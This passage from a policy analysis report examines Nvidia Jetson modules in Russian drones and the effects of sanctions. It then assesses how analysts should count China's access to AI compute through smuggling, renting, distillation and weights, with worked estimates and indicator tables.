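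The used market is a plausible source in general but a less convincing one for this missile. Tom's Hardware reads the chip's markings as March 2025, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives October 2025. HUR reported the find in August 2026. Either date leaves little time for someone to buy, use and resell the module and for Russia then to build it into a missile, so a distributor probably sold it new.

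### How the parts reach Russia

No published investigation seems to have traced a particular Jetson from Nvidia to a Russian weapon. HUR has named three suppliers of V2U parts: Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic, Wavetel Technology and the Russian firm Khimevraziya. The Leetop minicomputer suggests one possible route, in which Russia buys a finished Chinese product with the American module already inside.

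The routes for other electronics are better known. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) found that buyers bought through long chains of distributors and used intermediaries in countries with weak enforcement. The sanctions research firm Kharon traced the purchases of one Russian importer, SMT-Aylogik. Its trade fell after the United States sanctioned it in 2023, but it kept buying through a smaller group of Asian partners.

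Studies of recovered parts usually count them by the manufacturer's home country. In 2022 RUSI, a British defence think tank, found at least 450 foreign components in 27 weapons, according to Shephard Media's *Russian weapons riddled with Western electronic components, RUSI finds*. A year later the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, examined 174 foreign parts from three drone models. American companies made 69% of them, according to B4Ukraine's *2/3 of foreign components in Russian drones are made in the US*, though China was the main supplier.

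Bondar's newer count includes only parts that could support AI. Of 705 processors, memory chips and sensors from Russian drones, more than half came from American companies and less than 9% from Chinese ones. But she says such components reach Russia mainly through China. An analyst who looked only at brands would therefore underestimate China's role, but might conclude from customs records alone that China makes the parts.

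These figures count catalogued parts, so they are weak evidence of how many of each Russia buys. China also matters much more for the rest of the drone. RUSI (2025) found that China dominates production of motor magnets, older kinds of chips, and sensors. Chinese exports of drone parts to Russia were growing while China tightened its controls on exports to Ukraine.

### What sanctions have changed

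The KSE Institute study *Export Controls Have Reduced but Not Eliminated Russia's Access to War-Critical Technology* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) concludes that controls have seriously reduced Russia's imports of the 50 types of goods the allies consider most important. Earlier KSE work put Russia's imports of critical components at more than $22 billion in the first ten months of 2023, according to *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2024).

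Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, reported in April 2026 that Dutch chips had disappeared from Shaheds, while American, Swiss and Japanese parts remained (RBC-Ukraine's *Supplies of drone components to Russia being cut off* (2026)). A month later he said that Chinese parts were replacing Western ones (RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026)). Militarnyi's *New Components and Foreign Parts Manufactured in 2025 Discovered in Shahed Drones* reports his estimate that sanctions on drone electronics cost Russia at least $7 billion in a year. The estimate is preliminary, and Vlasiuk's job is to promote sanctions.

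There is much less evidence about substitutes for the Jetson. HUR keeps finding it in new weapons, so Russian engineers either lack an equally good replacement or haven't needed one. Simpler guidance can run on something cheaper. The first Molniyas already had basic target tracking and reportedly cost about $300, a price that could hardly have included a $249 computer. Losing access to Jetsons might therefore set back the V2U's search for targets but not stop drones from tracking targets that an operator has already picked.

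Stockpiling would also be easy. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the later Molniya-2s in September 2025. At that rate, equipping every Molniya-2 with a Jetson would take 26,400 modules a year and cost about $6.6 million at the entry-level price. If Russia had already bought that many, even a fully effective ban might make no difference for a year or more.

### How well the guidance works

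Nobody has published a comparison of hit rates for the same drone with and without onboard guidance under the same jamming, which would settle the question. Russian manufacturers' claims are a poor substitute. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has said the drone has hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like that of a drone under human control.

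Still, guidance can be worth having even if it often misses. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 60 of every 100 attacks, and operators hit the target in half of the other 40, for 20 hits. If onboard guidance hits the target in a quarter of the jammed attacks, the total rises to 35. With a $5,000 drone, about the price of a well-equipped Molniya, the cost per hit falls from $25,000 to about $15,000. Even if sanctions raised the price of the module tenfold, each hit would cost about $21,000.

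With these made-up figures, Russia would keep using the module if a sanction only raised its price. To stop Russia using it, a sanction would have to make modules unavailable or force Russia to use a much worse computer.

### Parts and skill

Western companies such as Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson modules, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. So the module alone can't explain why one country's drones work better than another's.

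Bondar's comparison of Russian manufacturers supports this. Kronshtadt, which has close ties to state research institutes, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but she found no evidence that it had fielded one. Its Orion drone is full of American commercial parts. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. The Molniya drone, by contrast, was started by volunteers in garage workshops. It reached the front by May 2024, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked in combat.

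But Kronshtadt was attempting something much harder, so its failure doesn't show that it had worse engineers. The Molniya's success also suggests that the skill needed for simple guidance isn't very rare. The Gillis described how hard it is to copy complex weapons such as stealth fighters, but that difficulty applies much less to a plywood drone.

Skill matters more for making the drones reliable and using them in large numbers. ZALA seems to have reused software from its civilian inspection drones, and it reportedly retrained the Lancet's network on better data. The Russian defence ministry's Rubicon centre sends experienced drone operators to the front as instructors, and Ukrainian units noticed abrupt improvements in Russian tactics. Bondar says in CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* that such capabilities "cannot be built, can only be grown", and she concludes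 that battlefield results depend on training as well as hardware.

A control on large training clusters would not have stopped any of this. An analyst estimating when another country could field similar drones should assume that country can get the modules and look instead at its engineers, pictures of likely targets, test flights and operator training. Those signs may come late. HUR publicly described the V2U about four months after Russia had probably begun using it.

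## How published assessments count the routes, with a worked estimate

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gives AI about a page of its annual threat assessment, which mainly covers the year ahead. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and believe it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They say it has a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and growing partnerships abroad. They write that only a few regions can make advanced chips, and that China and the United States both want to design and produce them at home. They don't mention smuggling, rented compute, distillation or stolen weights in the AI section.

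The same agencies do trace routes for drugs. They name the countries that supply fentanyl's ingredients, describe how traffickers mislabel shipments and hide drugs in passenger cars, and judge that some gangs have probably changed their routes because of tighter border security. The agencies may well have a similar account of AI chips in a classified version, but a reader who sees only the public section on AI would think China is building its AI at home.

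In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) comes much closer to assuming diffusion. He mentions access to banned chips but gives most weight to distillation, which he thinks lets Chinese developers close gaps without the compute they would otherwise need. He measures what Chinese models can do instead of adding up these inputs, and treats the result as a proxy for the combined effect of American controls and Chinese ways around them. He cares more about what the models can do than about how far they trail American ones. For example, he would ask whether a policy could stop Chinese models from sustaining certain kinds of autonomous hacking by 2028.

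An analyst who works this way can't leave out a route, because a model's test score reflects everything that went into the model, including components unknown to outsiders. But the score is available only after the model exists, and it doesn't show which route a government should close. The Rumsfeld Commission counted inputs as well as outputs partly because inputs appear earlier. Remler's main text also doesn't cover rented compute or stolen weights, although Chinese firms probably got more compute by renting than by smuggling. His recommendation that the Commerce Department report twice a year on China's AI supply chains would help here.

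Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from a company that sells threat intelligence, is an earlier forecast. In May 2025 its analysts put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones and thought the gap was shrinking. They expected Chinese chipmakers to fall short of demand, and they warned about espionage, distillation and sales to proxies of sanctioned buyers. (They use "diffusion" to mean the spread of AI through a country's own economy, so their claim that diffusion will decide who benefits from AI isn't about foreign components.)

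It is hard to tell whether the gap shrank. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, but it used its own tests, while Recorded Future relied on public ratings calculated from head-to-head comparisons of models. Recorded Future recommended watching indicators including investment, applications and patents. Patents are weak evidence about routes, since a company can patent a product whether it developed the underlying model on Chinese, rented or smuggled chips.

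The AI 2027 scenario goes furthest in the other direction by assuming that China steals the weights of a leading American model. That assumption is at least explicit, so readers can dispute it.

| Assessment | Routes it includes | What it leaves out | What it watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community, AI section | Chinese chip design and production, talent, data, funding, partnerships | Smuggling, rented compute, distillation, stolen weights | No stated indicators |
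| Remler | Banned chips, distillation, and Chinese open weights as a source for other countries and groups | Rented compute, stolen weights | Test scores, prices, adoption, training compute |
| Recorded Future | Chinese chips, espionage, distillation, purchases through proxies | Everything since May 2025, including the Supermicro charges | Company developments, investment, patents, applications |
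| Epoch AI, smuggling study | Legal imports, Chinese chips, smuggled chips | Rented compute | Indictments, press investigations, resellers in China |

### The access effect and the performance effect

Remler plots the same hacking scores in two ways. One chart shows the American lead widening, and the other shows Chinese models climbing towards dangerous levels of skill. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how both can be true.

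They start from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that could classify images in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for the work they do, and better methods needed fewer operations. In their notation:

**performance = fₐ( fₕ( investment ) )**

The function fₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and fₐ converts operations into a model's performance. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more performance, so the actors with the largest budgets can build more capable models than before, which is the *performance effect*.

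Suppose training a model with a dangerous skill takes 10²⁵ operations today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year. A small laboratory with enough compute for 10²⁴ operations will be able to train such a model in about two years. By then, a leading laboratory with enough compute for 10²⁶ operations will be able to train a model that would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. The leader will still have 100 times as much compute as the small laboratory and may have found new skills that nobody has assessed.

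An analyst who assumes indigenous development therefore makes a different mistake for each kind of target. For a fixed capability, the estimated date is too late, but a country limited to its own chips will eventually reach that capability. At the frontier, a country that needs foreign chips to keep up will need them until its own factories can match its rival's supply.

Tasks where extra performance stops being useful are an exception. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from improving on that, and everyone else catches up. Recognising a vehicle well enough for a drone to hit it may be a similar task.

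The basic model assumes that actors can use only the models they train themselves, which is a strict form of the indigenous assumption. Pilz and colleagues later relax this, noting that actors can also use a leader's model through its online service, download its weights if the leader publishes them, or steal them. Actors who download weights don't have to wait for training to become cheap. In the example above, the small laboratory would wait two years to train its own model, but only several months for a suitable open-weight release if the usual lag held.

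The two effects come from an earlier paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

### How fast the cost of training falls

The speed of the access effect is very uncertain. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates suggest that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A laboratory with a tenth of the necessary compute would wait about 25 months for better methods to make up the difference at the lowest rate, and less than seven months at the highest.

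Evidence also suggests that small developers gain less from new methods than large ones. Earlier researchers had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested explained a gain of less than 10 times. Using other studies, they estimated that the untested ones contributed a further factor of less than 10, for a total gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

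Most of the remaining gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard of accuracy, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher standard. If this pattern holds, a terrorist group or small state with a few dozen chips benefits much less from published methods than the figure of 22,000 suggests, while a large Chinese laboratory gets most of the benefit. But Gundlach and colleagues worked with models of fewer than 30 million weights, so their figures for large models are extrapolations.

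*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have ever more compute. In that case, export controls would give a laboratory with few chips a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and it might find some.

Methods also differ between developers. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), progress at the frontier came mainly from compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method added a factor of 7.5. But the compute that individual developers needed to reach the same capability differed by a factor of up to 61. A laboratory's chip count is therefore a poor guide to what it can do unless an analyst also knows how well it uses the chips.

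If the leaders keep their best methods secret, others catch up more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers should still catch up eventually if the field shares some of its advances, as DeepSeek and others currently do. Chips also affect how fast a laboratory finds new methods, because researchers need them to run experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) therefore suggests that restricting compute may also slow progress in methods. An analyst who overlooks smuggled chips may underestimate a laboratory's future methods as well as its present compute.

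### Six months of smuggled chips

Suppose an analyst counts the chips that China bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025, but not the smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimated that the publicly alleged smuggling, almost 300,000 H100e, equalled about a quarter of this legal and domestic stock, which implies a stock of about 1.2 million. Its median estimate for all smuggling, including what nobody has detected, was 660,000. The analyst's count is then too low by a factor of:

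**(1.2 million + 0.66 million) ÷ 1.2 million = 1.55**

To express this as time, the analyst needs to know how fast compute is growing. If it doubles every nine months, the missing chips are worth:

**9 months × log₂(1.55) = 9 × 0.63 ≈ 5.7 months**

On these assumptions, the analyst would expect China to reach its actual level of compute nearly six months late. The same calculation for other omissions gives:

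| What the analyst counts | What China can actually use | Ratio | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and domestic, 1.2 million | With 290,000 smuggled, 1.49 million | 1.24 | 2.8 |
| Legal and domestic, 1.2 million | With 660,000 smuggled, 1.86 million | 1.55 | 5.7 |
| Legal and domestic, 1.2 million | With 1.6 million smuggled, 2.8 million | 2.33 | 11.0 |
| Legal and domestic, 1.2 million | With 660,000 smuggled and 1 million rented, 2.86 million | 2.38 | 11.3 |
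| Domestic only, 740,000 | With legal imports and 660,000 smuggled, 1.86 million | 2.51 | 12.0 |
| Domestic only, 740,000 | With legal imports, 660,000 smuggled and 1 million rented, 2.86 million | 3.86 | 17.6 |

The domestic figure is the 1.2 million minus ChinaTalk's estimate of 460,000 H100e in legal purchases. ChinaTalk's count of Chinese chips is higher, at 904,000, and using it would reduce the 12-month error to about 10.5 months. Many of these chips contain foreign dies and memory, so a strictly indigenous stock would be much smaller than either number. The rented figure of one million is ChinaTalk's estimate from 2026, so its date differs slightly from that of the other figures.

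How many months a route is worth depends on which other routes the analyst has already counted. The smuggled chips are worth 5.7 months when added to the legal and domestic stock. If the analyst has already included a million rented H100e, the smuggled chips increase the total by only 30%, which is worth 3.4 months. For the same reason, a government that ends smuggling will gain less time if Chinese firms can still rent compute.

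### Where the six months could be wrong

The nine-month doubling time describes newly sold computing capacity worldwide. Chinese firms can't buy freely on the world market, so their stock may grow more slowly, and each missing chip would then take longer to replace. If their stock doubled every 18 months, the error would rise from 5.7 months to 11.4.

Another approach estimates how long Chinese factories would need to produce the missing chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, and at that rate Huawei would need nine months to make the missing 660,000. But only about 500,000 of the 880,000 have Chinese memory, so if foreign memory ran out and production with Chinese memory stayed the same, Huawei would need about 16 months. Output from other Chinese chipmakers would shorten both periods. This method is better for estimating what China would lose without smuggling, because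 Chinese factories, not the world market, would have to fill the gap.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Remler cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would have more than ten times China's compute if it exported no advanced chips. At nine months per doubling, a tenfold gap amounts to about 30 months. Yet he estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only 3 to 12 months over the past two years.

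Better methods explain part of the difference. If compute doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5 times a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the two together are equivalent to 7.6 times as much compute each year:

**months = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(7.6)**

A tenfold gap then corresponds to about 14 months, which is closer to the lag that Remler reports. Distillation and published methods could explain much of the remaining difference. By the same formula, leaving out 660,000 smuggled H100e makes the estimate of China's capability about 2.6 months late rather than 5.7. If methods improve more slowly, the error is closer to 5.7 months. For a single laboratory, the error could be far larger in either direction, because a factor of 1.55 is small compared with the 61-fold differences between developers.

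The calculation also treats scattered smuggled chips as if they were all in one place, so it may overstate how much they help with a frontier training run.

Finally, buyers who lose one route can turn to another. If officials stop 400,000 H100e of smuggling in a year and the buyers replace half of it by renting, Chinese firms lose only 200,000 H100e. Other buyers may switch to Huawei's chips or rely more on distillation. An analyst who subtracts the whole 400,000 would overstate the control's effect.

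### Reporting the result

A single total or date is of little use to a government choosing between policies when the estimates are this uncertain. An assessment should give a range for each route, the probability that the route stays open, and the signs that would change that probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst expects China to have 4 million H100e in a year's time from its existing stock and its own factories. Foreign routes could add more, with these invented probabilities:

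| Route | Compute added if it stays open | Probability that it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 900,000 H100e | 20% |
| Smuggling | 500,000 H100e | 70% |
| Renting abroad | 1 million H100e | 50% |

If the three routes are independent, the probability that all of them close is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. An analyst who assumed indigenous development would get the total right only in that case. In the two most likely outcomes, licensed imports stay closed and smuggling continues. The total is then 4.5 million if renting ends and 5.5 million if it doesn't, each with a probability of 28%. The average over all outcomes is about 5 million, but a government that saw only the average wouldn't know how much the total depended on renting.

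The routes are probably not independent. If renting ends, firms have more reason to smuggle. If that raises the probability that smuggling continues from 70% to 85%, the probability that all three routes close falls from 12% to 6%. But a government determined to enforce its rules might act against renting and smuggling at once, which would raise the probability that all three close. Analysts should estimate how likely each route is to stay open if another closes.

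The amounts need ranges too. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling ran from 189,000 to almost 1.3 million H100e, so the 500,000 in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Each route has its own indicators:

| Route | Signs that it is growing | Signs that it is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | CXMT puts more wafers into HBM, and more developers train large models on Ascend chips | Factories leave machines idle because nobody can service them |
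| Licensed imports | Sellers report revenue from deliveries, and Beijing lets buyers import | Licences expire unused |
| Smuggling | Customs records disagree more, and inspectors can't find chips that cloud companies bought | Fewer dealers advertise, and their prices rise |
| Renting abroad | Chinese firms sign new leases, and power use rises at sites such as those in Johor | BIS refuses licences, and Chinese tenants leave |
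| Distillation | Linked accounts switch to a new American model soon after its release | Chinese models fall behind on tasks that software can't mark |
| Released weights | Open models catch up on private tests | Developers keep their best models closed |
| Stolen weights | A laboratory releases a model far better than its chips and earlier work can explain | Few public signs |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. A rise in that premium could mean that smugglers are bringing in fewer chips or that more buyers want them, so an analyst also needs to know how many dealers are still selling.

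The signs also differ in how much warning they give. An increase in CXMT's wafers comes about five months before the finished AI chips. A suspiciously good model reveals theft only after the thief has used the weights. The developer's security logs might reveal the theft sooner, just as a cloud company's customer records would reveal renting. Satellites can find data centres but can't show whose work is running inside.

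Analysts should decide in advance how much each sign would change the estimate. For example, if BIS refused most applications after the 17 February 2027 deadline and Chinese tenants left Johor, an analyst might cut the probability for renting from 50% to 20%. With the other two probabilities unchanged, the chance of the 4.5 million outcome would rise from 28% to 45%, and the chance of the 5.5 million outcome would fall to 11%.
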